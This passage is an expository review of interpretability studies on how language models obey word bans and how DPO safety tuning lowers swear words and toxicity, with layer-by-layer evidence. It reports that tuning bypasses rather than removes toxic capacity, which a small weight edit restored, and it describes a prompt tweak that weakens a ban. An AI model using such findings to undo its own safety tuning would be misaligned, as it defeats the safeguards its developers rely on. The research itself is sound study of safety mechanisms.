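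Two sets of learned weights make this possible. One set determines where the head attends, by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. In this head, the query reflects the word that the model is currently predicting, so it matches best wherever that word has already appeared. The other set determines what the head adds to the residual stream. If the head gives a share *a* of its attention to a position whose vector is *x*, the score of token *t* changes by roughly

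$$\Delta z_t \approx a \; W_U[t] \cdot W_{OV}\,x$$

where *W*<sub>OV</sub> is the second set of weights and *W*<sub>U</sub>[*t*] is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. In most heads the product has no particular sign for the attended word. In a suppressor head it is negative. If it were −5, for example, and the head gave the word 60% of its attention, the word's logit would fall by 3 and its odds against any unaffected word would fall about 20 times. With 1% of the attention, the fall would be a negligible 0.05.

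McDougall and colleagues checked both halves of this mechanism in the head's weights. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, a query for a token matched that same token better than any other. For 84.70%, attending to a token made it one of the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most. When they removed everything the head did except this mechanism, 76.9% of its effect on the model's output remained.

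GPT-2 small had no safety tuning or instruction training. It developed this head only by learning to predict text, a task in which the head helps the model avoid repeating words by mistake.

The suppressor heads in Llama-2 look similar to the GPT-2 head. The ten most important gave the forbidden word 19.64% of their attention on average, compared with 0.86% for the other heads. Wang and colleagues also gave each head a token's embedding and measured how much the head raised that token relative to others. The top ten averaged −1.22 and the rest +0.12. The top heads also attended more to the forbidden word when it was the correct answer, just as the GPT-2 head attends to words that the model is already predicting. Chat training may therefore have adapted heads that pretraining had already produced, but Wang and colleagues did not check this in the base model.

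### Why Wang and colleagues call the mechanism messy

Llama-2 has no mechanism as simple as the one line of code a programmer could use to enforce the ban, which would set the forbidden word's score to minus infinity. The twelfth most important component, a head in the last layer, gives the forbidden word 0.04% of its attention. A head in layer 19 attends to the word far more and suppresses the tokens it attends to more strongly, yet it isn't among the 35 components. Wang and colleagues could not fully explain how even one of the suppressor heads selects what it attends to. They concluded that the components work in different ways and are more like "messy heuristics" than a simple algorithm.

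They also found a way to exploit one of these heuristics. With "floor" as the forbidden word, the model completed the Golden Gate Bridge sentence with "California" 96.3% of the time. When they added "from California" to the instructions' description of the model as an obedient assistant, the probability of "California" fell to 17.7%, and the top answer became "San Francisco", which isn't a state.

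The same components were responsible. Restoring the top suppressor head's original output raised the probability of "California" to 37.3%, restoring the top three heads raised it to 59.9%, and adding the top four MLPs raised it to 94.3%. Evidently, these heads respond partly to a word being in the prompt and likely to come next, whether or not it is forbidden. Some of the thousandfold drop in the main result may therefore have come from mentioning "California" rather than forbidding it, since the harmless bans never mentioned the word.

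The trick also worked on the 13-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues did not find a version that worked on the largest model, but they had not analysed its heads in the same detail. They suggest that a more capable model might have a cleaner mechanism. They also think it possible that heads and MLPs are the wrong units of analysis, and that the mechanism would look simpler if described another way.

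### A logit-lens comparison of successes and failures

Wang and colleagues left out bans that had little effect, so their data can't show what goes wrong when a model says the forbidden word anyway. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) compares successful and failed bans in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with 28 layers numbered 0 to 27. The paper's first version, from January 2026, had several errors, including a normalization step that the lens applied twice at the last layer. Rana corrected them and reran every experiment, and the results below come from the rerun.

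The study used 2,500 questions with a clear one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is" or "Spill the". Rana first measured the probability of the expected word without a ban, then added an instruction not to use it and drew 16 answers to each question. The expected word appeared in 5% of answers when its original probability was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. A logistic curve describes the trend:

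$$p(\text{violation}) = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0)$$

Here *P*<sub>0</sub> is the word's probability without the ban. The curve predicts averages well, but individual questions vary widely around it.

For the layer-by-layer comparison, Rana sorted the questions by whether the model's single most likely answer under the ban contained the word. These are the results for the 903 questions where the word started at 0.8 or above:

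| | Word avoided (465 questions) | Word produced (438 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Final probability without the ban | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Final probability with the ban | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Layer 27 MLP's contribution to the word's logit, with the ban | +9.7 | +12.4 |
| Layer 27 attention's contribution, with the ban | −1.2 | −0.8 |

Through layer 21, the word's probability stayed near zero in both groups, with or without the ban. Without the ban, it then rose in almost the same way for both groups. With the ban, it peaked around layer 25 and then fell in the group where the model avoided the word, but kept rising through the last layer in the group where the model produced it.

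The successful cases fit the definition of late suppression. A late fall alone would be weaker evidence, because the probability of "Berlin" also fell near the end of Llama-2's layers with no ban in place. Here, however, the word's probability climbs to 0.93 when the same questions are asked without a ban. The long flat stretch is less informative, because the logit lens reads early and middle layers poorly and Qwen's ordinary answers also appear late. A ban could therefore hardly have shown up on this plot before layer 22.

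The final figure of 0.22 probably understates how well the successful bans worked, because the lens measures only the word's first token. When Rana measured the whole word, its probability in this group fell by 0.90 on average, to at most 0.10.

Activation patching gives stronger evidence about timing. Rana kept the ban in the prompt but replaced the residual stream at the answer position, after a chosen layer, with the vector from the run without a ban. The remaining layers then ran as usual. In a sample of 125 successful cases, making the replacement after layer 25 or earlier raised the word's probability by at most 0.07. Making it after layer 26 raised the probability by 0.24, and after layer 27 by 0.38, which is the ban's whole effect on this sample because no layers remain to run. After the replacement at layer 25, layers 26 and 27 could still use information about the ban from elsewhere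 in the prompt, and they undid most of the change.

Replacing the attention output of any one layer had a much smaller effect, never more than 0.10. As in Llama-2, no single layer's attention seems to account for the suppression.

Rana also asked whether naming the word could backfire. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. In the 62 failures where the word started below 0.2, its probability rose by an average of 0.41. Rana treats this as priming, in which mentioning a word makes it more likely. But the rise partly follows from the definition of failure, since a word that starts below 0.2 usually has to gain probability to become the top answer. A second proposed sign of priming, greater attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not", did not distinguish failures from successes. It appeared in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

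### Whether the forbidden word loses or other words gain

Rana attributes failures to MLPs that push harder towards the forbidden word and attention that pushes less hard against it. The table shows both differences, but the MLP difference is much larger (2.7 logits at layer 27, compared with 0.4 for attention). In the successful cases, the last layer as a whole still adds about 8.5 to the forbidden word's logit. If the word's probability falls anyway, it is probably because the logits of other words rise even more. Rana didn't track these substitutes, so the study can't show how much of the change comes from lowering the forbidden word's logit and how much from raising theirs.

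Research on ordinary negation suggests that the words competing with a forbidden word could matter a great deal. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". A model could handle these by promoting animals and then suppressing amphibians, or by building a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes mammals directly. They applied the logit lens to the output of attention in layers 10 to 18 of two models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. In over 80% of examples, at least one layer promoted words related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". In over 30%, at least one layer suppressed words for the idea being negated. Both effects were most common at layer 14.

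Late layers sometimes reduced accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer on only 50.5% of the negated prompts, although adding "not" shifted its scores in the right direction on 97.4%. When Zhou and colleagues stopped attention in the later layers from bringing in information from the rest of the prompt, accuracy rose to as much as 67.8%. The middle layers often had the right answer on these prompts and the later layers overrode it, roughly the reverse of Rana's successful cases, where the late layers enforce the instruction.

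This may be because "not a gas" has an obvious positive meaning, so a model can look for solids and liquids, whereas "Do not say Paris" doesn't indicate what to say instead, and Paris is still the correct answer. A word ban may therefore have to rely more on suppression, as the runner-up pattern in Llama-2 also suggests.

A third study found the important layers elsewhere. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, disabled the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time on prompts that contained "do not mention" and a word. Heads in layers 0 to 7 tended to suppress the word. The strongest suppressors were around layers 8 to 13, the strongest amplifiers were in layers 12 to 17, and heads from layer 20 onwards mattered less. Disabling a head also changes what later layers do with its output, an effect excluded from the direct contributions measured in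 the two earlier studies. An early head could be essential for finding the ban and a late one for acting on it, in which case disabling heads would make the early one look more important, and measuring direct contributions the late one. The studies also used different models and prompts, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

Mann and colleagues also tested nine open models for "ironic rebound", in which forbidding a word makes it more likely. Eight showed it, most strongly when related text followed the instruction. But the baseline was the same kind of prompt with a very long stretch of text after the ban. A word is often more likely soon after it is mentioned, so the mention may cause most of the rebound, rather than the prohibition.

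### The white bear study

In psychology experiments that began in 1987, telling people not to think of a white bear could make the thought more prominent. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (May 2026), Ramnauth and Scassellati looked for a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote 136 prompts about 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and self-harm. Each prompt had five versions. One gave no extra instruction, and the others asked for the concept, banned it by name, banned it by description, or banned something unrelated.

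Models named the concept in 48.3% of outputs when the prompt asked for it, in 10.0% when there was no extra instruction, and in a reported 0% when the prompt banned it. Yet outputs written under the ban were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than outputs written with no extra instruction. Average similarity was 0.285 with the ban and 0.273 with no extra instruction, a difference of 0.23 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). For instance, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

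The zero rate under the direct ban is weak evidence that the ban worked, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded outputs that named the concept from their analysis of the bans. The direct ban has 375 outputs, compared with 408 for the version without an instruction. If all 33 missing outputs were excluded for naming the concept, the true rate was about 8%, only slightly below the 10% with no ban.

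The small shift towards the topic is also weak evidence. Banning something unrelated, such as flowers, raised similarity to the original concept from 0.275 to 0.299, about twice the increase from banning the concept itself. Outputs under the unrelated ban could still name the concept, which inflates their score a little, but they did so only slightly more often than outputs with no instruction. Perhaps any prohibition changes the style of the answer in a way that raises the score, which would explain the effect without a lingering trace of the forbidden concept.

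Ramnauth and Scassellati also trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's activations whether a concept is present. At the token positions linked to the concept, the average probe score after layer 4 was 0.88 under the ban, 0.87 with a request for the concept, and 0.07 with no instruction. The first two prompts contain the word, so their high scores mostly confirm that the model had processed it. At the last position of the prompt, where the answer begins, the ban's effect on the scores peaked at layer 3 and shrank in deeper layers.

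Banning a concept by description also raised the probe scores, and this replicated in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT. Repetition of the word therefore can't explain the increase, though the description still brings the concept into the prompt. Overall, scores were highest when the prompt asked for the concept, lower when it banned the concept, and lowest when it did neither, so the models keep information about a forbidden concept. Probe scores don't show whether the word was ever likely to come next, and Ramnauth and Scassellati describe their evidence as correlational.

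### How far a word ban resembles a trained safety habit

Chat models learn to obey bans when developers train them to follow instructions. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Rana ran the corresponding base model, so their results don't show which parts of the mechanism came from that training. Still, a ban and safety tuning both discourage a model from using a word it would otherwise be likely to produce, and Rana's violation rates suggest that the more likely the word is, the more often the model uses it despite the ban.

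A suppressor head lowers the probability of a word by attending to an earlier copy of it. An instruction that bans a word always contains that copy, but a safety-tuned model may avoid a word that isn't in the prompt. For example, the prompt "Holy" contains no swear word, so if a tuned model continues it with "cow", a suppressor head can't have lowered the swear word's probability in the same way. MLPs are a better candidate because they don't need an earlier copy. Suppressor heads could play a part when a user's request names a dangerous substance, since the word is then in the prompt.

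Bans also target particular words, while safety tuning is supposed to cover a kind of content. In the Llama-2 results, the effect of a ban spreads somewhat to close variants, such as from "Football" to "Futbol", but this is far from covering every insult or every way to describe a poison. Mann and colleagues similarly note that their own prompts are much simpler than the content policies used in real products.

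Some obedience happens in a model's written reasoning rather than between its layers. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models play an Italian-language version of Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using certain related words. When told which words to avoid, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b produced a valid description 97.4% of the time if it could reason in writing first, and 72.2% if it couldn't. Written reasoning lets the model try out descriptions before it gives one, which a lens plot for a single token would not show.

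In Candussio and colleagues' tests of Google's Gemma-3-4b, a written ban raised the share of valid descriptions to 91.2%, from 34.0% when the model didn't know the forbidden words. They also tried two ways of enforcing the rules from outside. Setting the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, a pure form of late suppression, gave 98.5%. Pushing the residual stream away from the forbidden concepts at layer 29, about 85% of the way through the network, gave 55.7%. Information about a concept at a late layer evidently doesn't always give good control over the word.

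A ban changes no weights, and this is its most important difference from safety tuning for the layer question. Everything in Llama-2 that promotes "California" after "the state of" is still there, so on every run something has to oppose it or promote another answer. Safety tuning, like other training to withhold a word, can change the promoting weights themselves, which makes early diversion possible. Late suppression under a ban is therefore only weak evidence that a safety-tuned model avoids swear words in the same way.

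## Training a model away from swear words: experiments from 2024 to 2026

Lee and colleagues were the first to show directly, layer by layer, how a model processes a swear word that training has made less likely. They looked for the parts of GPT-2 medium that promote swearing, then trained the model to avoid toxic text. After training, the model continued "Holy" with "cow", and the researchers checked what had happened to the parts that promote swearing.

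### Reading a neuron as a list of words

Each neuron in an MLP has a key vector as well as a value vector. The key vector determines how strongly the neuron responds to the residual stream *x*. For keys *k* and values *v*, the output of the whole MLP is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \mathrm{GELU}(k_i \cdot x)$$

The activation *m* measures how active a neuron is. GPT-2 computes it with GELU, a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into values between about −0.17 and 0. An "inactive" GPT-2 neuron therefore usually still adds a little of its value vector, with the sign reversed.

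In 2022, Geva and colleagues showed how to read a value vector as words. Lee and colleagues repeat the derivation, which follows from the way softmax turns sums into products. If *u* is a token's row in the unembedding matrix, then adding one neuron's contribution gives

$$p(\text{token} \mid x + m_i v_i) \;\propto\; e^{\,u \cdot x}\; e^{\,m_i (u \cdot v_i)}$$

The product of *u* and *v* does not depend on the prompt, so you can compute it once for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the largest products are the ones the neuron promotes when it is active. Suppose the product is 2 for some swear word. At an activation of 3, the neuron multiplies the word's weight in the softmax by *e*<sup>6</sup>, or about 400. At an activation of −0.1, it multiplies the weight by 0.82. This calculation ignores the final normalization and how later layers respond.

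GPT-2 medium has 98,304 value vectors, too many to read one by one. To narrow them down, Lee and colleagues trained a probe to tell toxic from non-toxic comments using the model's last-layer activations. Their data came from a public collection of 561,808 labeled comments, and the probe correctly classified 94% of the comments they held back for testing. Because the probe is a direction in the residual stream, they could look for the value vectors closest to it in direction.

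Many of these vectors promote recognizable kinds of abuse. The one they examined most closely belongs to neuron 770 in layer 19 (counting from 0 to 23), and its top tokens include "shit", "crap", "garbage" and "trash". A neuron in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". All seven vectors they list are in layers 12 to 19, in the second half of the network but before the last four layers.

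### What the training pairs taught

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected continuations. Lee and colleagues built 24,576 such pairs from Wikipedia sentences. For the preferred continuation, GPT-2 finished the sentence by choosing the most likely token at each step. For the rejected one, they used a technique called PPLM to nudge the model's activations during generation until their own toxicity probe rated the text as toxic.

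The training mostly taught GPT-2 to avoid a toxic style while otherwise writing as it had before. It didn't specifically teach the model to prefer "cow" after "Holy", because the training pairs were not designed to contrast a swear word with a milder word in the same position.

The loss can also fall without a drastic change at any one word. At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Lee and colleagues set the constant β to 0.1. For the loss to fall to about 0.1, the log-probability of the preferred continuation must rise by about 22 relative to that of the rejected one. Over continuations of 20 tokens, that averages 1.1 per token, which changes the odds between two words by a factor of three. Training stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs.

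The researchers tested the tuned model on 1,199 prompts that others had selected because they draw extremely toxic text from language models. An automatic scorer, Perspective API, rated the text's toxicity from 0 to 1. The average score fell by more than half, from 0.453 to 0.208, but the text was still far from clean. The model also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity (lower is better) rising from 21.7 to 23.3.

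Lee and colleagues also tried subtracting a single toxic vector from the untuned model's residual stream at the last layer. This is late suppression by construction, because nothing before the last layer changes. Subtracting neuron 770's value vector brought the toxicity score down to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction brought it down to 0.245. These are the five most likely next tokens on three prompts where the original model's first choice was "shit":

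| Prompt | Original model | Neuron 770's vector subtracted at the last layer | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So I'm starting to think she's full of" | shit, it, crap, herself, something | it, herself, the, shit, something | it, herself, shit, surprises, crap |
| "You are such a piece of" | shit, work, trash, garbage, ass | work, shit, "s", art, human | work, art, shit, trash, cake |
| "Holy" | shit, crap, cow, hell, fuck | Cow, Grail, cow, "!", Cross | cow, crap, Grail, shit, smokes |

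The two methods ranked the same word first every time, apart from a difference in capitalization. Editing the last layer and training the whole network can evidently produce the same substitute, so the output doesn't show which layers made the change.

The substitutes also ranked high in the original model, with "it" and "work" second and "cow" third. Llama-2 similarly tends to use its next candidate when a prompt forbids the first. After training, the swear word still ranks third or fourth. On the second prompt, the new word changes the meaning of everything after it. "Piece of work" is normally an insult too, but the tuned model continued with text about being a fan of "your work".

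### The swear word's curve before and after training

For their layer-by-layer plot, Lee and colleagues collected 295 prompts on which the untuned model's next token was "shit". They applied the logit lens to both models after every layer and between each layer's attention and MLP, then averaged the word's probability over the prompts.

In the untuned model, the steps that raise the word's probability most are all MLPs. After DPO, the same layers raise it far less. This looks like early diversion, since under late suppression the word's probability in the tuned model would first have climbed about as high as in the original.

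The comparison between the two models is unusually well controlled because training barely changed the weights. Every parameter's cosine similarity with its original value is above 0.99 (1 would mean the same direction). The unembedding matrix changed the most, but still very little. The lens is therefore almost the same in both models, and its biases should affect both curves about equally.

The plot shows probabilities, which makes differences between the models hard to see when a word's probability is low. If training lowered a word's logit by 2 relative to all the others, a probability of 0.5 would fall to 0.12, which is easy to see. A probability of 0.001 would fall to 0.0001, and both values would look like zero on a linear axis. The two models may therefore start to differ several layers before their curves visibly separate.

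The choice of prompts also makes a drop more likely. Lee and colleagues kept only prompts on which the untuned model ranked this word first, so almost any further training, even on unrelated text, would probably have lowered the word's average somewhat. They did not tune a second copy on harmless pairs, which would have shown by how much. I doubt this effect explains most of the drop, because toxicity scores also fell a long way on a separate set of prompts, but it makes the size of the drop hard to interpret.

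The plot shows only the swear word. The substitute varies from prompt to prompt ("it", "work", "cow"), so there is no single substitute to plot, and Lee and colleagues didn't compute a logit gap. The MLPs in the tuned model push less towards the swear word, but we don't know at which layer the substitute overtakes it, or whether some layers also push more towards the substitute.

### How tiny changes add up to an offset

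Training can halve a model's toxicity while barely changing its weights. The value vector of neuron 770 still promotes "shit" as strongly as it did before training, but the neuron activates less. Lee and colleagues measured the activations of the most toxic neurons over 20 generated tokens per prompt and found that they were lower in the tuned model.

A neuron's activation depends on the residual stream that reaches it. A comparison of the two models' residual streams just before the MLP in layer 19 showed a consistent shift, called an offset, in one direction away from the region that activates neuron 770.

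Much of the offset comes from MLPs in earlier layers. The value vectors in those layers had moved very slightly in the opposite direction to the offset. But most GPT-2 neurons are inactive on any given prompt, which under GELU means that their activations are small negative numbers. A negative activation reverses the direction of the value vector it multiplies, so a change away from the offset adds to it.

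As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose training moves each value vector by −0.0001 along the direction of the offset, and each neuron's activation is −0.1. One neuron then contributes a negligible 0.00001, but the 40,960 neurons in ten layers together contribute about 0.4. This changes the residual stream that reaches layer 19, even though no single weight has changed noticeably.

This mechanism supports reading the plot as early diversion. The neurons that promote the word are still in place, but their input doesn't activate them, and that input already differs before the layers that promote the word most. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the model's capacity for toxic text instead of removing it, and they could restore the original toxicity with a small edit to the tuned weights.

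Lee and colleagues conjecture that the change is spread out because of a penalty, common in this family of training methods, on outputs that drift too far from the original model's. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, and in a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, fine-tuning on artificial tasks produced localized "wrappers" in late layers. If Lee and colleagues are right, the training method partly determines whether a model learns late suppression or early diversion.

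The learning rate might matter as much. The researchers used a rate of one millionth for about 1,500 updates. With their optimizer, a weight could have moved by only about 0.002, even if every update had pushed it the same way. Changes that small almost have to be spread across many weights to have any effect. The researchers also ask what would happen if safety tuning updated only the late layers, which would confine the change to the end of the network, but they didn't test this.

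### How much the toxic neurons explain

The toxic neurons' activations drop along with toxicity, but that doesn't establish how much of the drop in toxicity they cause. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) measured that share directly. Andrew Lee, who led the earlier study, is a co-author. In the 2025 version, they tuned four pretrained models (GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B) with DPO on the same 24,576 pairs.

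Their test is a form of activation patching. They ran the untuned model but fixed the activations of selected neurons at the average values that those neurons have in the tuned model. Then they scored the text that came out. If *T* is the average toxicity score, the share of DPO's effect that the selected neurons reproduce is

$$\text{share} = \frac{T_{\text{untuned}} - T_{\text{patched}}}{T_{\text{untuned}} - T_{\text{DPO}}}$$

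Yang and colleagues first patched the 256 neurons whose value vectors aligned most closely with the toxicity probe. In GPT-2 medium, this lowered the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO lowered it to 0.210. Patching therefore achieved 24% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2 medium, compared with 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. The untuned GPT-2 medium has a higher score here than in Lee and colleagues' work because Yang and colleagues used a different automatic scorer.

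A stricter definition counted a neuron as toxic only if its top ten tokens included a swear word, slur or sexual term. By this definition, GPT-2 had 59 toxic neurons, Mistral had 14, Llama had 7 and Gemma had 3. Patching these neurons produced even less of the effect, 19.7% in GPT-2 and under 2% in each of the other models.

If anything, the method should overstate the toxic neurons' share. A neuron that promotes swear words is probably barely active at most positions and very active at a few. Fixing it at its average removes those peaks, whereas DPO may only have lowered them. The small shares are therefore good evidence that dampening these neurons isn't the main way DPO works, particularly in the three newer models.

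### Small shifts in half the network

Yang and colleagues then looked at every MLP neuron. As in the first study, the value vectors had hardly changed, with cosine similarities of 0.99, even though the learning rate was ten times higher. The activations had all shifted a little. To measure the effect of each shift, the researchers multiplied the neuron's activation by its value vector and projected the result onto the toxicity probe, before and after DPO.

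Between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less to toxicity after training, and the others contributed more. The size of a neuron's shift was essentially uncorrelated with how toxic its value vector was. DPO's effect on toxicity is thus the difference between the total decrease and the total increase, which are both large and nearly equal, rather than the result of turning off the neurons that promote swearing.

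They sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups. A value vector can point along the probe ("toxic-aligned") or against it ("anti-toxic"), and the neuron's activation in the untuned model can be positive or negative. Invented numbers show how each kind can reduce toxicity:

| Neuron | Value vector along the probe | Activation before and after | Contribution to toxicity before and after |
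|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-aligned, positive activation | +1 | 0.50, then 0.40 | 0.50, then 0.40 |
| Toxic-aligned, negative activation | +1 | −0.10, then −0.15 | −0.10, then −0.15 |
| Anti-toxic, positive activation | −1 | 0.30, then 0.40 | −0.30, then −0.40 |
| Anti-toxic, negative activation | −1 | −0.10, then −0.05 | 0.10, then 0.05 |

Training lowers activations in the toxic-aligned groups and raises them in the anti-toxic groups. Lee and colleagues had already described the case in the first row. In the last row, the neuron's value vector opposes toxicity, but a negative activation reverses its effect. The neuron was therefore adding a little toxicity, and training brings its activation closer to zero.

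In GPT-2, 90% of the neurons in the four groups have negative activations, which fits the earlier finding about inactive neurons. In Llama, the groups are about equal in size.

Patching all four groups together gave these toxicity scores:

| Model | Untuned | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
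| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

Together, the four neuron groups lower the score more than DPO does in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as much in the other two models. Yang and colleagues also added the groups one at a time. In GPT-2, the toxic-aligned neurons with positive activations lowered the score to 0.407, and adding the anti-toxic neurons with negative activations lowered it to 0.216, which was almost the full effect. In Llama, the same two groups lowered it only to 0.465, and the other two groups produced most of the reduction.

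The four groups reproduce DPO's effect, as their definition suggests they should. They contain every neuron whose shift reduced toxicity as the probe measures it, and leave out every neuron whose shift increased it, so patching them should match or beat patching the full set. But patching these MLP neurons would have done little if the probe had measured something irrelevant to what the model writes, or if DPO had worked mainly through attention's direct contribution to the output. Patching the neurons that shifted toward toxicity raised toxicity in all four models, to 0.853 in GPT-2.

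In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues reduced toxicity without using the tuned model. They took the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with or against the probe and changed each one's activation by 1% in whichever direction reduced toxicity. This matched or beat DPO's toxicity score in every model, although the text overlapped somewhat less with real Wikipedia continuations. Very small changes to about half the neurons are therefore enough to produce the effect, whether or not DPO makes exactly these changes.

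### What the correction means for the layers

The net reduction in toxicity is negligible in roughly the first ten layers of each model and then tends to grow, with the largest contributions in later layers. This pattern does not establish that suppression happens late, because Yang and colleagues measured every layer with a probe trained on the last one. Representations drift between layers, so such a probe could miss changes in the early ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for part of the trend.

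Later layers would also show larger changes if tuning had acted on early layers. Once the residual stream has shifted, every later MLP receives a different input and writes a different output, so the effect accumulates. Measuring what each layer writes therefore can't separate the layers that start the change from those that pass it on.

GPT-2's MLPs do promote the swear word less after DPO, as the plot of the 295 prompts shows, and no later result contradicts this. The correction attributes the drop to a slight shift in nearly all the neurons, rather than to a few dozen swearing neurons switching off. Because the change is not confined to a small part of the model, it is harder to monitor or edit. Yang and colleagues suspect that this also makes the tuning fragile, because a disturbance almost anywhere could upset the balance.

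A weakness of their account is that it uses a single direction to represent toxicity. In GPT-2, they split this direction into three, which roughly corresponded to strong obscenities, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of value vectors then pointed along at least one of the three and against another, so most neurons no longer belonged to a consistent group. The four groups may therefore depend as much on the probe as on the model.

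A curve for one swear word also covers only part of what people mean by toxicity. *Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) relates toxic behavior to internal representations in more than 20 OLMo, Llama and Mistral models and scores six kinds of toxicity separately. Sexually explicit text tends to depend on individual words, while a threat such as "I know where you live" depends on context and contains no single word whose logit would be worth plotting.

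Yang and colleagues scored whole passages of generated text and did not trace any word through the layers. The only layer-by-layer comparison of a swear word before and after a model was trained to avoid it is still a single plot from a 24-layer model from 2019.

### Softer wording that comes from pretraining

All of these experiments treat the base model as swearing freely. That is fair for GPT-2, which OpenAI released before chat assistants were common. Newer base models may already avoid some words, because their developers filter the pretraining text or because that text contains conversations with cautious chatbots.

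Refusals are the clearest evidence that this can happen. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that models with no chat training refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. The chat versions refused 90% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. In two of the models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism.

Commenters on *Base LLMs refuse too* offered two explanations for why the models refused. One pointed out that neither Gemma 2 nor Qwen 1.5 was trained on unfiltered web text. Another thought the wording of the prompt might be enough to cause the refusals. Assistants in ordinary writing often decline to do harmful things, so a model predicting what an "assistant" would say should predict some refusals, and probably fewer from a "henchman".

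The main attempt at a measurement for single words grew out of a team's failed plan to bet on which words the White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt would use at briefings. The team tried to get an "uncensored" model, one altered to stop refusing, to imitate her, but it kept producing milder words. In April 2026, the website Morgin.ai published the team's article on why this happened. One team member, the pseudonymous llmmadness, reported in *Research Reveals AI Models Show 'Flinch' Effect in Word Probability Allocation* that base models with filtered training data assigned charged words only a fraction of the probability that models trained on open data did. The team calls this gap the flinch and measured it in seven pretrained models from five developers.

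One example is the sentence "The family faces immediate _____ without any legal recourse", where the expected word was "deportation". A Pythia model that had learned from the Pile, an open collection of text, ranked "deportation" first after training on Leavitt's words. A Qwen model given the same training ranked "financial" first, which doesn't fit the rest of the sentence.

If the finding is right, safety tuning can't be the only source of softer wording, since these models hadn't been safety-tuned. But the measurement has serious problems, and readers on the forum Hacker News identified most of them within hours.

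Measuring the flinch requires knowing how probable a word ought to be. A benchmark listed on GitHub measures it where the charged word is "the obvious next token in a sentence". "Deportation" is not obvious here, because these models read from left to right and must predict the word after "The family faces immediate" before they reach "without any legal recourse". In the discussion, as reproduced on frontpage, one reader searched the web for the opening words and found them followed by "eviction", "grief", "challenges", "financial" and "uncertainty". Another gave the full sentence to Claude Opus 4.7, which returned "eviction". Qwen may put "financial" first simply because that is a good prediction.

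Using an open-data model as the standard doesn't solve this, because the models differ in much more than filtering. They were trained on different text, gathered at different times and mixed in different proportions. A model trained on more financial news and less political news would give "deportation" a lower probability even without any filtering.

A third reader asked for a control group of words that no developer would have a reason to filter, such as "sausage" and "cauliflower". The discussion doesn't point to one, and it would help a great deal. The quantity of interest is how much more the filtered model lowers charged words than neutral ones:

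$$F = \log\frac{p_{\text{open}}(\text{charged})}{p_{\text{filtered}}(\text{charged})} - \log\frac{p_{\text{open}}(\text{neutral})}{p_{\text{filtered}}(\text{neutral})}$$

Suppose the open-data model gives charged words an average probability of 0.20 and the filtered model gives them 0.05, a fourfold difference. If the same models give neutral words 0.30 and 0.15, they differ twofold on ordinary words too, so only the remaining factor of two is specific to charged words. Even that would not prove that filtering was responsible. Proving it would require training two otherwise identical models, one with the filter and one without.

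The toxicity scores from Yang and colleagues suggest that pretraining softens wording less than one would expect from the flinch. On the same 1,199 prompts, the untuned Gemma-2-2B scored 0.488 and GPT-2 medium scored 0.545, a small difference compared with the effect of DPO. If the comment about Gemma 2's training data is right, the model could still readily produce toxic text despite the filtering. However, the prompts were chosen to provoke such text, and filtering might have more effect where the context less strongly favors an offensive word.

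The flinch is also measured from outputs, so it doesn't show which layers lower a charged word's probability, or whether any layer does. A model that rarely saw a word in pretraining may never have developed neurons that promote it strongly. Its lens curve for that word would be low and flat, as in early diversion, but a later edit would have no dormant capacity to reactivate.

This complicates the comparison between a base model and its tuned version, because subtracting one gap from the other shows only what tuning added. If the base model already ranked the substitute above the swear word after pretraining, the difference could be close to zero at every layer, even though the tuned model almost never swears. GPT-2 medium avoids this problem because measurements showed that its base version ranked the swear word higher. With a newer model, an experimenter should first check that the base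 version does too, and ideally add a third curve from a model trained on unfiltered text.

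## The first words of a refusal, layer by layer: studies from 2024 to 2026

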